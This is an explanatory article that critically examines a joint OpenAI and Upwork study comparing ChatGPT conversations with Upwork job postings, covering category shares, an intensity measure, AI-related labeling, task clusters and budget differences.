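# The OpenAI and Upwork study of how AI is changing freelance work

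## What the study is and how Upwork works

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Upwork, an online marketplace where businesses hire freelancers, published a joint study of freelance work on 10 November 2026. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients advertise for on Upwork. They found that people often use ChatGPT for writing and advice, while clients look to freelancers more for technical work, design and video. Kinds of work that are common in ChatGPT have tended to make up a smaller share of Upwork's advertisements since early 2023, though there are many exceptions. Advertisements that involve AI are more likely than others to combine tasks that clients seldom used to request together. Their fixed budgets are about 52% higher than those of other advertisements for the same kind of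 work in the same month, and freelancers on hourly contracts log about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. AI-related projects therefore look bigger, but the hourly rate offered is only about 1.5% higher.

### From posting to payment

Almost all of these numbers come from advertisements, so it matters how, and how often, an advertisement on Upwork leads to paid work.

In April 2026, Upwork (2026) reported that its marketplace had more than 18 million professionals in 130 categories of work. The study uses a classification with 64 subcategories. Clients in the United States alone post more than 1 million jobs a year, according to Upwork (2025). Measured by client spending, India and the Philippines are the largest sources of freelancers after the United States, according to the company's 2025 annual filing, as cited in Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean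 better hourly pay* (2026).

A client posts a job with a title, a description, the skills they want, and either a fixed budget or an hourly rate. They can invite particular freelancers or wait for proposals. According to Upwork's help pages, applying can require Connects, the platform's tokens, and a freelancer can pay extra to move a proposal up the list. The client shortlists some applicants, declines others, and sends one an offer with a rate, dates, and milestones if the work is done in stages. The freelancer can ask for changes, and accepting the offer binds both sides.

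On a fixed-price contract, the client puts the money for a milestone into escrow, where it stays until the freelancer submits the work and the client approves it. On an hourly contract, the freelancer records hours and the client pays for them. If a client offers $1,000 for a website, a freelancer who needs 20 hours earns $50 an hour, and one who needs 50 hours earns $20. A client who offers $30 an hour sets the rate but not the total. When the contract ends, the client leaves feedback. Upwork condenses a freelancer's record into a percentage called the Job Success Score, which affects which freelancers clients see. The ChatGPT version of Upwork's search, for instance, favours people at 90% or above.

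A posting shows what a client offers to pay for a job, but it may not lead to a hire. If clients post 100 chatbot jobs at $1,000 each and 80 bookkeeping jobs at $600 each, chatbots are the bigger business by posted value, at $100,000 against $48,000. But if clients hire for only 30 of the chatbot jobs and 60 of the bookkeeping jobs, bookkeeping is ahead in money that could reach freelancers, at $36,000 against $30,000. Of the study's main measures, only the hours come from jobs that clients filled. Upwork must know how often AI-related postings end in a hire, but Chin and colleagues did not report it.

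### The authors and the series

Caroline Chin, Alex Martin Richmond and Carl Shan of OpenAI wrote the study with Shagun Kala, Nadav Kunievsky and Teng Liu of Upwork. It came out as a web page, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, with links to a short list of takeaways and to the full report, which explains the methods.

The study belongs to a series also called "Work at the Frontier". The idea behind the series goes back to OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (April 2026), a framework covering 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. It separates occupations at risk of automation from those likely to grow, change little, or reorganise. The series is about reorganisation, in which the job survives but its daily tasks change. When the series began in July, OpenAI promised regular findings "to guide policy and practice" in *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026).

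The first report, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), examined more than 800,000 work-related messages from American ChatGPT users in eight groups of occupations, such as design, sales and law. A language model matched each message to a work activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation does. Chin and Richmond then checked whether that activity belonged to the sender's own occupation. Most messages (61.5%) were for generic tasks such as emails, summaries and scheduling. Another 21.8% fell within the sender's occupation, and 16.8% fell within someone else's. Excluding the generic messages, 43.5% of the remainder belonged to another occupation, a figure OpenAI has repeated since, including in the Upwork study.

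The figure is correct but easy to misread. About one in six work messages crosses an occupational line, not nearly one in two. Crossing a line also doesn't necessarily mean doing something new. A designer who always wrote her own marketing copy and now does it with ChatGPT counts as having crossed over, because the measure is based on O*NET's list, not her own past work. Chin and Richmond acknowledged that they could not observe how the same people would have divided their work without AI, or whether anybody used the output.

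The second report, which OpenAI introduced in September in *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), examined whether workers keep using ChatGPT for such tasks. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 gave the main numbers in *OpenAI最新研究* (2026). Among about 6,200 workers whom OpenAI followed from April to July, those who had used ChatGPT for a given outside task one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for the same task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. Outside tasks that a worker had already tried rose from 13.1% of AI-assisted activity to 25.9%. Some of that rise may be automatic, because the list of tasks a worker has already tried can only get longer.

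Neither report could show what happens to specialists when other people use ChatGPT to do similar work. If a salesperson analyses her own customer data in ChatGPT, an analyst may lose work, or perhaps nobody would have hired one. ChatGPT's records cover only the conversation, so they can't show which. The third report uses Upwork's job postings to address this gap, because they record what clients still want from other people.

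### What the two companies stand to gain

Upwork is a close customer of OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development*, an Upwork vice-president recalls wanting the company to become an "OpenAI shop". Its Job Post Generator, which drafts postings for clients, originally used OpenAI's GPT‑3.5. Its assistant, Uma, and some of its checks for scam postings combine Upwork's data with OpenAI's models, and every employee has ChatGPT Enterprise. Upwork has also had an app inside ChatGPT since 9 April 2026. At launch, the app helped clients draft a posting and then sent them to Upwork, but they can now publish without leaving the chat. The two firms also offer Upwork's freelancers AI training and certificates, through a programme that The AI Economy's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026) dates to December 2025. OpenAI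 has its own plans in this market, and its *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) announced a jobs platform alongside its certificates.

So both companies would like AI to change freelance work without eliminating it. Upwork's earlier study, *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace*, had already reported as one of its headline findings that substitution by AI is "real, but limited and transitional".

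None of this makes a count wrong. It matters more for which counts get made and published. The study reports many shares but leaves out the total number of postings and the hiring rates, which it could have included. However, it also reports a difference of only 1.5% in hourly rates, and a company promoting AI certificates would not choose to find a premium that close to zero. When OpenAI (2025) launched its certificate courses, it cited research that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a posted rate is not a worker's earnings.

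A less obvious problem is that OpenAI's models are used at several points in the measurement. One may have drafted the job posting, a GPT-powered classifier at Upwork labels the posting as AI-related or not, and GPT 5.6 Luna sorted the ChatGPT conversations. If a drafting tool spells out tasks that a client writing alone would have left out, some of the change in postings since 2023 is a change in wording. Comparing AI-related postings with others from the same month avoids part of this problem, but not if clients who want AI work also draft with AI more often. That seems likely, but Chin and colleagues did not test for it.

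Outsiders can check the study only in part. The full report includes the regression equations, the complete instructions for classifying ChatGPT conversations and a summary of those for postings, but it doesn't say whether outsiders can access the postings or conversations themselves. The nearest public substitute for the ChatGPT data is a download that OpenAI released two weeks earlier with *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). It covers nearly 100 countries but sorts usage into 165 general work activities instead of Upwork's 64 subcategories, so anyone trying to rebuild the comparison would first have to match the two sets of categories.

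### Shares, numbers and what AI does to demand

Much of the study concerns shares, meaning the percentage of all postings that belong to one kind of work. A share can rise even when the number of postings for that work falls. For example, a marketplace might have 1,000 postings, 100 of them for video, and two years later have 700, 84 of them for video. Video's share would have risen from 10% to 12%, even though there were 16 fewer video postings.

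The example is close to the real situation. Chin and colleagues report that content writing postings fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Overall postings therefore fell too, though they don't say by how much. They also report that video and animation postings grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. If overall postings fell by a quarter over the same period, the number of video and animation postings stayed about the same, and if they fell by more, that number dropped.

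AI may replace freelancers, which economists call substitution, or increase demand for them, which they call complementarity. Both can happen with the same client. For example, a shop owner might pay a writer $500 for product descriptions one year, then write them with ChatGPT the next year instead of posting the job. That second year, she also sketches a customer-service chatbot in ChatGPT and pays a developer $800 to connect it to her order system. The first change is substitution, and the second is complementarity because the developer's job would not have existed otherwise. Upwork's records would show one posting in each year and a $300 increase in spending, even though the writer lost $500 of work.

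A rising share is weak evidence for complementarity, because a share can rise without any new demand. If the shop owner had dropped the writer and hired nobody, developers' share of the marketplace would still have risen, because the total included less writing. One remedy is to compare other work with work that AI barely affects. A study publicised by the Oxford Internet Institute did this with freelance postings. It sorted skills into substitutable, complementary and unaffected, then tracked the first two relative to the third after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The OpenAI and Upwork study has no unaffected group, and its authors concede that their data limit what they can establish about substitution.

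### Why look at freelancers at all

Freelance markets are a sensible place to look for early change. Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, from the research arm of a corporate-card company, notes that a firm can cut back on freelancers without severance or an HR process, by letting contracts run out and posting no new jobs. Freelance work also tends to come as a defined task, such as a blog post or a logo, which a language model can most easily take over. New kinds of work can appear just as fast. A client who wants something that has no job title yet can describe it in a posting the same day, or buy one piece of what used to be a whole role.

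The same features make freelancers unrepresentative of other workers. An employer whose copywriter has less to write can give her other work, and will often prefer that to dismissing her, whereas a client who needs no copy doesn't post a job. The comparison covers only remote, digital work, which leaves out nurses, electricians and most of the economy. Upwork is also a single marketplace, so a client who moves to a competitor looks the same in its data as one who moves to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT sample comes from individual consumer accounts and includes personal as well as work conversations, and the people in it can't be matched to clients on Upwork. Chin and colleagues say that neither dataset represents the labour market as a whole.

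The authors state plainly that their comparisons of prices, hours and task combinations are descriptive and do not identify causal effects. For example, a well-funded start-up may want a chatbot and also have a large budget for anything it commissions. Its postings would widen the gap between AI-related and other budgets even if AI had not raised the price of any project. The authors compared postings within the same kind of work and the same month, which deals with differences between fields and trends over time, but they did not adjust for who the client was. In their conclusion, they go further than in their methods section and make a causal claim, that "AI is changing not just the tasks people perform" but how those tasks are divided and combined. That may well be right, but the study was not designed to collect the evidence needed to show it.

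## What people ask ChatGPT to do and what clients hire freelancers to do

The study begins by comparing how ChatGPT conversations and Upwork job postings are distributed across Upwork's categories of work, such as Content Writing or Video & Animation. If people are using ChatGPT instead of hiring freelancers, the categories that are common in ChatGPT should have lost share on Upwork. Between 2023 and 2025 they mostly did, but the link is weak, and it is barely visible among the categories whose share changed most between early 2025 and early 2026.

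### Sorting the conversations

For the ChatGPT list, Chin and colleagues sampled conversations from consumer accounts, aiming for 5,556 a month from January 2025 to June 2026, or about 100,000 in all. GPT 5.6 Luna processed up to the first five user messages in each conversation, and no researcher read the messages. The model labeled each conversation with the Upwork subcategory, out of 64, that best matched what the user wanted, or "none of these". It also labeled the conversation's purpose as work, personal, schoolwork or unclear.

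The study then excluded schoolwork, conversations with an unclear purpose, and anything that matched none of the subcategories. That left 36,896 conversations, a little over a third of the target. Content writing makes up 14.5% of these remaining conversations, which is higher than its share of all ChatGPT use.

Upwork's subcategories describe services for sale, but ChatGPT users often want something that only resembles one of those services. The published instructions to the model show how it handled such cases. A question about filing a household's taxes goes under "Other - Accounting & Consulting". A résumé counts as Professional & Business Writing, along with grant applications and technical documents. Customer Service & Tech Support covers requests for answers to users' problems, so a question about why a phone won't update could go there. On Upwork, a posting in that subcategory comes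 from a company that wants to hire a support agent, whereas the person asking about their phone is more like that company's customer.

Chin and colleagues did not publish an error rate for the sorting. Errors would have to be very common to change the share of a large category like content writing much, since it has more than 5,000 conversations. Small categories are more sensitive to errors. Software testing (QA Testing) makes up 0.08% of the sample, or about 30 conversations, so mistakenly adding another 30 would double its share.

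For its list, Upwork counted all its postings from January to June 2026, whether or not they involved AI, and calculated each subcategory's share. It did the same for the first half of 2025 to see what had changed.

### More writing in ChatGPT, more design and video on Upwork

Content writing accounts for 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of the postings. The gap is proportionally wider for professional and business writing, at 10.2% and 0.4%. Design, video, testing and digital marketing make up a larger share of the postings than of the conversations. The table gives some of the figures that Chin and colleagues published. They did not publish the last column, which is calculated from the two before it. For example, content writing's share of postings fell by 0.57 points to 1.27%, so it must have started at 1.84% and fallen by 31%.

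| Kind of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations, Jan 2025–Jun 2026 | Share of Upwork postings, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share in a year, in points | Same change, relative to the starting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Writing | 14.45% | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |
| Professional & Business Writing | 10.18% | 0.41% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Customer Service & Tech Support | 6.52% | 1.23% | +0.11 | +10% |
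| Art & Illustration | 5.91% | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Corporate & Contract Law | 3.86% | 1.29% | +0.49 | +61% |
| Financial Planning | 3.72% | 0.37% | −0.10 | −21% |
| Graphic, Editorial & Presentation Design | 2.30% | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Video & Animation | 1.02% | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |
| Digital Marketing | 0.94% | 8.51% | +0.19 | +2% |
| Web & Mobile Design | 0.15% | 5.16% | −0.68 | −12% |
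| QA Testing | 0.08% | 8.70% | +0.58 | +7% |
| Data Extraction/ETL | 0.08% | 0.37% | −0.29 | −44% |

Chin and colleagues suggest that people turn to freelancers when the work needs specialised tools, expertise or a finished product. This explanation fits most of the table, and it is plausible because a chatbot can write a blog post in the chat window but can't deliver a tested app.

The percentages don't show how much writing people do on ChatGPT or Upwork. Content writing's share of conversations is about eleven times its share of postings, but a conversation may take two minutes and cost nothing, while a posting may lead to months of paid work. Suppose a small firm has 100 ChatGPT conversations in a year, 90 about writing and 10 about its website. It also posts ten jobs on Upwork, one for a writer and nine for web developers. Writing is 90% of its conversations and 10% of its postings.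 But if the writer's job is a $20,000 company history and each web job is a $200 repair, writing is 92% of the firm's freelance budget. The first report in the series counted messages, and OpenAI similarly warned that a message is not "an hour of work, a completed project, or a job".

Mixing personal and work conversations makes the comparison even less clear. Someone who asks for a funny poem for a birthday card is unlikely to have hired a poet otherwise. Nearly 6% of the conversations fall under Art & Illustration, but the published figures don't show how many of those had a business purpose. Personal use of these accounts has also been growing. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) cites OpenAI data showing a steady decline in work-related messages on consumer ChatGPT from July 2024 to December 2025. The model had already labelled each conversation as work or personal,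 so Chin and colleagues could have published the comparison for work conversations alone, but they reported only the combined figures.

### Which kinds of work gained and lost share

Mobile development's share of postings rose the most between early 2025 and early 2026, by 2.27 percentage points, from about 5.5% to 7.8%. Video and animation had the next largest gain, at 1.38 points. Web development's share fell the most, by 1.98 points, followed by web and mobile design at 0.68 and content writing at 0.57.

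Chin and colleagues list the 15 largest gains and the 15 largest losses in share of postings. The gains add up to 6.35 percentage points, so about six or seven postings in every hundred would have to change category to turn the 2025 mix into the 2026 mix. Mobile development and video account for more than half of the gains. The shares of most of the 64 subcategories changed very little over the year.

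Changes measured in percentage points tend to be larger for big categories, so the relative changes in the table rank the categories differently. Data extraction, collecting data and converting it into a usable form, lost only 0.29 points, but that was 44% of its share. The share for corporate and contract law grew by 61%. Content writing lost nearly a third of its share in one year, after larger losses before that.

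These gains came in a shrinking market. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's overall postings fell 19.1% in the first half of 2026. If that is the change from a year earlier, postings for mobile development rose by about 14%, but postings for video and animation fell by about 6% even though their share rose.

### ChatGPT intensity

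To connect the two lists, Chin and colleagues gave each subcategory a score for how far it tilts towards ChatGPT, which they call ChatGPT intensity:

ChatGPT intensity = ln (share of ChatGPT conversations, second half of 2025 ÷ share of Upwork postings, first half of 2023)

A subcategory with equal shares scores zero, because the ratio is 1 and the natural logarithm (ln) of 1 is 0. Content writing's share of ChatGPT use was about three times its baseline share on Upwork, so its score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A subcategory only a third as common in ChatGPT as on Upwork would score about −1.1. The logarithm puts the two at equal distances from zero. (For content writing, the authors' text uses ChatGPT data from the first half of 2025, while their chart uses the second half. They don't explain the difference, but it is unlikely to matter much.)

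They then compared each score with the change in the subcategory's share of postings between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025. They had to exclude AI Apps & Integration because it had no postings in early 2023, which left 63 subcategories.

Content writing is the study's leading example of a subcategory with high intensity and a falling share. It probably made up around 4.8% of Upwork's postings in early 2023, a third of its average ChatGPT share of 14.45%. By early 2025, its share of postings was down to 1.84%. The study doesn't report how far total postings fell, but these shares allow an estimate. If postings for content writing fell two to three times as much as postings overall (the study gives only "more than twice"), total postings fell by roughly 25% to 40%. The number of postings for video and animation, the study's example of low intensity, was therefore probably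 level at best, despite its gain in share.

The score is meant to measure what people prefer to do with ChatGPT relative to what they used to delegate, but it can also be high because few clients ever hired for that kind of work on Upwork. Financial planning accounts for 3.7% of conversations but was only about 0.5% of postings in early 2025. Many of those conversations may be about people's own savings, and someone who would never have paid a freelancer for a savings plan doesn't take work away from one by asking ChatGPT.

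### The 63 subcategories

Chin and colleagues sorted the 63 subcategories by whether their intensity was above or below zero and whether they had gained or lost share. Substitution would predict that high-intensity subcategories lose share and low-intensity ones gain it, and 43 of the subcategories (68%) fit that pattern. Another six had high intensity but gained share, and the remaining 14 had low intensity but lost share.

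Many of the 63 subcategories would match even if ChatGPT use had nothing to do with freelance demand, so 43 matches is weaker evidence than it sounds. The number expected by chance depends on how many of the 43 had high intensity and lost share and how many had low intensity and gained it, which the study doesn't report. Suppose the split was 20 and 23. With the exceptions included, 26 subcategories would have high intensity and 37 low, while 34 would have lost share and 29 gained it. If intensity made no difference, 34/63 of the 26 high-intensity subcategories would lose share, giving about 14 matches, and 29/63 of the 37 low-intensity ones would gain share, giving about 17 more. With this split, chance alone would produce about 31 matches.

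Other plausible splits give similar results. With 10 subcategories falling and 33 rising, chance would produce about 35 matches, and with 30 falling and 13 rising, about 33. The actual number of matches is therefore about 8 to 12 higher than chance would produce. In the example with 20 falling and 23 rising, 77% of high-intensity subcategories lost share, compared with 38% of low-intensity ones. Even with the least favourable of these splits, a gap as large as the real one would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred if the subcategories were independent.

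The 64 subcategories aren't quite independent. Their shares always add up to 100%, so a boom in one kind of work lowers the others' shares. Related kinds of work also tend to move together, and four of the subcategories are types of writing and editing. The count weights every subcategory equally, regardless of its size or how much its share changed. The tendency seems real, but its strength is hard to quantify.

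Knowing the split would also help show how strong the evidence for substitution is. ChatGPT may have replaced freelancers in work that is common in ChatGPT and shrinking on Upwork, but other kinds of work may have gained share only because writing declined. If most of the 43 subcategories are growing, the direct evidence for substitution comes from only a few.

### Could the method have produced the pattern?

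Intensity and the change in share both use a subcategory's share of postings in early 2023 as the denominator. A shared denominator is often a reason for caution, because an error in it will make both measures wrong.

Intensity and the change in share are both calculated from a subcategory's share of postings in early 2023, so an unusual number of postings in that period distorts both in the same direction. Suppose a subcategory normally accounts for 4% of postings and 8% of ChatGPT conversations. Its intensity is ln 2, or 0.69. If a burst of postings raised its share to 5% in early 2023, and the share was back at 4% by late 2025, its intensity would fall to ln 1.6, or 0.47, and it would appear to have lost 20% of its share. Unusually few postings in early 2023 would raise both numbers. Such errors would make high-intensity subcategories appear to gain share, but Chin and colleagues found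 that they tended to lose it. Using the early 2023 share in both measures may therefore hide part of the relationship, but it can't have created it.

A bigger problem is that the comparison starts in the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was already out, so it misses any drop in the hiring of writers in the first few months after launch. It also has no figures from before 2023 to show earlier trends. Clients may have been moving their budgets from articles to video for years to reach their customers, and the chart would look much the same. Separating such trends from the effect of ChatGPT requires a comparison with the period before its launch, which several other studies of freelancers have made.

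The study also measured ChatGPT use at the end of the period, when most of the fall in postings had already happened. High intensity therefore describes what people were using ChatGPT for by then, and can't be treated as a predictor of the fall.

Personal conversations could make the link between ChatGPT use and freelance work look weaker or stronger than it is. If they are spread across the subcategories independently of freelance demand, they add noise and make a real link look weaker. But people write a lot of text for private reasons, so personal use probably raises the intensity of the writing subcategories. If freelance writing shrank for another reason, such as websites getting fewer visitors from search engines, those conversations would make ChatGPT look more closely connected to the loss than it was.

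### The pattern fades in the latest year

Chin and colleagues ran the intensity comparison only through the second half of 2025. Their list of the biggest gains and losses runs through the first half of 2026, so readers can use it to check roughly whether the tendency continued.

Being more common on Upwork than in ChatGPT did little to separate the kinds of work that gained share from those that lost it. Ten of the 15 kinds of work that lost the most share are more common on Upwork, as are at least ten of the 15 that gained the most. The other five that lost the most are more common in ChatGPT: content writing, professional writing, art and illustration, financial planning, and market research. Some kinds of work that are common in ChatGPT gained share, including customer service and corporate law. Perhaps people who draft a contract with ChatGPT then want a lawyer to check it, which would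 be complementarity, but the figures aren't enough to confirm that.

This check is cruder than the study's own, since it covers only one year and the 30 subcategories whose shares moved the most. Still, it suggests that the shift away from freelance writing happened mostly in the earlier period. Content writing and professional writing together lost 0.67 points in the latest year. Seven kinds of technical and data work (web development, web and mobile design, scripts, data entry, data analysis, data extraction and network administration) lost 4.03 points, nearly three-quarters of the losses among the 30 subcategories.

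All seven kinds of work are rare in the ChatGPT sample. Either AI has little to do with their decline, or people are using AI for them outside the sample.

### What consumer accounts leave out

There is good reason to doubt that the sample is representative, because it contains only individual consumer accounts. It leaves out the accounts companies buy for their staff, the programming interface businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, and all products from OpenAI's competitors. For example, a firm that automated its product descriptions through the programming interface wouldn't appear in the sample.

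It probably leaves out coding agents too, AI systems that can open files, run programs and change code for the user. Chin and colleagues don't mention Codex, OpenAI's own agent. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which also covers only individual accounts, states that it excludes Codex and business accounts and so "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from ordinary ChatGPT.

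The omission could be large. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of individual users' output from the two products, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Among users on company plans, 17.3% used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the output. Software work made up the largest share of what people asked Codex to do.

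Counting tokens somewhat exaggerates the difference, because an agent working on a large program produces a lot of text that nobody reads. But counting conversations understates it. Asking Codex to rebuild a company's website would count the same as asking ChatGPT for a caption, and the Codex request might not be counted at all.

The growth of Codex also overlaps with the year in which web development lost almost two points of share. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, according to Johnston and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put it at more than 5 million. This growth helps less to explain the chart's figures for 2023 to 2025, because Codex appeared only in April 2025 and still had relatively few users that autumn, although programmers already had other AI tools.

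So web development's 0.46% share of ChatGPT conversations may be a poor measure of how often people build websites with AI. If the sample included coding agents, some technical subcategories that seem to contradict substitution might support it. Scripts & Utilities, which covers small automation programs, makes up 0.54% of conversations and was 1.34% of postings in early 2025, so its share of AI use would have to be about two and a half times as large to match its share of postings. The share for web and mobile design would have to be nearly 40 times as large, which is much harder to believe.

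Coding agents don't fully explain the changes in share. They can write mobile apps as well as websites, yet mobile development gained more share than any other kind of work, and software testing gained too. Together, web development, web and mobile design, scripts, mobile development and testing had a net loss of only 0.16 percentage points of marketplace share, so the movement was mostly from some kinds of software work to others.

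One possible reason is that clients now build simple websites with AI but still want help with apps, which have to work on many devices and pass app store review. People who have made an app with AI may also need someone to test it. Or clients may be listing similar jobs under a different heading, since one product can have both a website and an app. Chin and colleagues did not check whether the jobs changed or only their labels. Reading a sample of software postings from each year would be one way to find out.

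The two subcategories named after AI, AI & Machine Learning and AI Apps & Integration, barely changed between early 2025 and early 2026. Neither is among the 15 biggest gainers, so neither can have gained more than 0.04 points. Demand for AI skills could still have grown a good deal, because a client who wants an AI-generated advertisement may post the job under Video & Animation.

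## Which postings count as AI-related and what they ask for

Because clients can post AI work under almost any subcategory, Chin and colleagues identify it with a label from Upwork's classification system. They call a posting AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools, or involves improving something AI produced. Their comparisons of tasks, budgets and hours depend on which postings get this label.

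### How a posting gets the label

One of OpenAI's GPT models judges whether a posting is, in the words of its instructions, "explicitly related to Artificial Intelligence (AI) or not". It reads the posting's title, description, required skills, category, subcategory and narrower specialisation. It also reads a summary of a "conversation" where one exists, though the study contains no explanation of whose conversation this is. The model answers yes or no and gives a brief reason.

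This can catch postings that a keyword search would miss, such as one for "a bot that answers customers from our manuals". But the label still depends on what the client asks for, not on how the freelancer does the work. A posting for an editor to tidy up articles drafted by ChatGPT counts as AI-related, but a posting for articles does not, even if the freelancer drafts them all with ChatGPT.

The model follows a second set of instructions to assign each AI-related posting to one of eight types. Chin and colleagues published the types' names but not the definitions the model uses, so the examples below are only illustrations.

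| Type of AI work | What a client might ask for |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure and engineering | Train a model to spot faulty parts in photographs |
| AI integration | Connect a chatbot to a shop's order system |
| Generative AI and creative production | Make an advertisement with an AI video tool |
| AI strategy, consulting and productization | Advise a firm on where to use AI, or turn an AI idea into a product |
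| AI support, training and labeling | Tag images or rate answers so that a model can learn from them |
| AI-augmented professional services | Do a company's market research with AI tools |
| Non-AI work supporting AI companies or projects | Design a logo for an AI start-up |
| Other AI work | Anything that fits none of the above |

The seventh type doesn't fit the study's definition. Designing a logo for an AI start-up requires no AI skills or tools and doesn't involve improving AI output. Chin and colleagues don't report how many postings belong to each type, so the seventh could account for a handful of postings or a sizeable part of the AI-related group.

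The study also gives no error rate for the classifier. Even a low rate could matter, because most postings have nothing to do with AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 postings are AI-related and the classifier finds them all, but it also wrongly labels 3% of the other 900 as AI-related. The AI-related group would then contain 127 postings, and 27 of them, about a fifth, would be there by mistake.

If such mistakes were random, they would make AI-related postings look more like the rest and hide part of any real difference. But they may not be random. A long, detailed posting has more places to mention AI in passing and probably describes a bigger job, so wrongly counting such postings as AI-related would exaggerate the differences.

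Postings that forbid AI could also be miscounted as AI-related, because they mention it. Zhu, Tyson and Hui studied a rival marketplace, Freelancer.com, in *The Invisible Hand* (2025) and removed such postings from their count of generative-AI jobs. They found only 135, compared with 16,277 that asked for generative AI, so the problem was small there, at least until their data ended in April 2024.

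### How many postings are AI-related

The text of the study doesn't give the share of all postings that are AI-related, and Upwork's other publications don't either. *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, from June 2025, reported that spending on AI-related work grew 25% in a year, but Upwork didn't give the share of postings or say how accurately it had labeled the work. Upwork (2026) also used a language model to sort AI-related jobs for its *Future Workforce Index 2026*, and its announcement of the results gave growth rates but no share of postings or error rate.

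Probably about 12% of postings that ask for at least two tasks are AI-related. This is a rough estimate based on the study's figure for pairs of tasks that clients already combined fairly often before generative AI, which are the great majority of all pairs. Of these pairs' current appearances, 13% are in AI-related postings. The estimate for postings is slightly lower because AI-related postings contain slightly more pairs each than other postings do.

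That is high compared with other counts. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that 2.8% of American job postings required AI skills in 2025, after the number of such postings rose 66% in one year. Using a list of skills and keywords, Zhu and colleagues classed 1.7% of Freelancer.com postings after ChatGPT's release as generative-AI jobs.

Freelance clients may want more AI work than employers do, and Freelancer.com's figure is older, but the labels also differ in breadth. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a much narrower label, counting only jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. That definition excludes making an AI-generated advertisement and designing the start-up's logo.

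### How 3,000 activities became 400 tasks

Upwork needed a finer breakdown than its subcategories to see what clients want done. It used a language model to write more than 3,000 short activity descriptions, based on its classification of work, past job postings and the skills attached to those postings. It then grouped similar descriptions into more than 400 task clusters.

The grouping began with Upwork's own language model, which turns each description into a list of numbers called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a program can place "edit product videos" near "cut promotional clips" even though they share no important words. Further AI comparisons and a manual review then refined the clusters. A posting's task bundle is the set of different clusters its activities belong to, so two activities from the same cluster count once.

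The study used the same clusters for every year, so a change in definitions can't be mistaken for a change in demand. But the clusters overlap. For example, a single posting can count towards both "Create and produce videos" and "Create and edit AI-generated video".

### From chatbots towards video and marketing

Building chatbots and machine-learning models was the largest cluster of tasks in AI-related postings in both 2023 and 2025, but its share of all tasks in those postings fell from 21.8% to 17.8%. If each posting counted towards the cluster only once, and the average AI-related posting included about 3.35 tasks, roughly 60% of AI-related postings in 2025 still included this work.

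The clusters that gained share include video production, managing social-media campaigns, marketing automation and integration with AI services, which usually means connecting a company's software to a model that another company runs. AI-written content, training programmes, cloud infrastructure, data and systems integration, and several other kinds of writing and data work lost share.

Most of the gaining tasks describe a finished product, such as a video, or a business function, such as running a campaign. Chin and colleagues take this as a sign that clients increasingly want freelancers who use AI as one part of a broader project.

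The decline of AI-written content fits the substitution pattern in the previous comparison. Someone who wants text written by AI can get it directly from ChatGPT, so they have little reason to pay a freelancer for it. This work was still popular in the summer of 2023, when "AI content creation" was among the AI terms that stood out in Upwork's data (Tech Brew, 2023).

A task can lose share within AI-related work and still grow. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, 2026) compared what freelancers earned from American clients in 2025 with the year before. Earnings from six skills with explicit AI content, such as AI integration and AI image generation, rose by 109% as a group. Earnings from chatbot development rose by 71%, so its share of the group's earnings fell by nearly a fifth. Earnings from AI integration grew by 178%, and those from AI video by 329%.

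Those figures come from jobs that clients filled and paid for, so they are useful evidence of the shift towards video and integration. But they don't show how large each skill was to begin with. Liu and colleagues mention only a minimum of $100,000 in total earnings per skill, and a skill near that minimum can quadruple without mattering much to the marketplace.

### The effective number of task clusters

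Chin and colleagues summarise the whole mix in one number. They take each cluster's share of the tasks in AI-related postings, square it, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

Effective number of task clusters = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Suppose there are four tasks with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The squares of the shares add up to 0.52 (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01). The effective number of tasks is 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9, so this mix is about as concentrated as one with two equal tasks. If the four tasks had 25% each, the squares would add up to 0.25 and the effective number would be 4.

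The effective number of clusters for AI-related postings rose from 14.6 in the first half of 2023 to 21.2 in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 45%. The postings are still fairly concentrated, given that more than 400 clusters are available.

Squaring gives large clusters far more weight than small ones, so the chatbot cluster dominates the calculation. An effective number of 14.6 means that the squares added up to 0.0685, and the chatbot cluster's 21.8% contributes 0.0475 of that. By late 2025 the total had fallen by 0.0213, while the fall in the chatbot cluster's share took 0.0158 off its own square. So about three-quarters of the change comes from one cluster out of more than 400. (This is approximate, because the chatbot shares are for whole years and the effective numbers are for half-years.)

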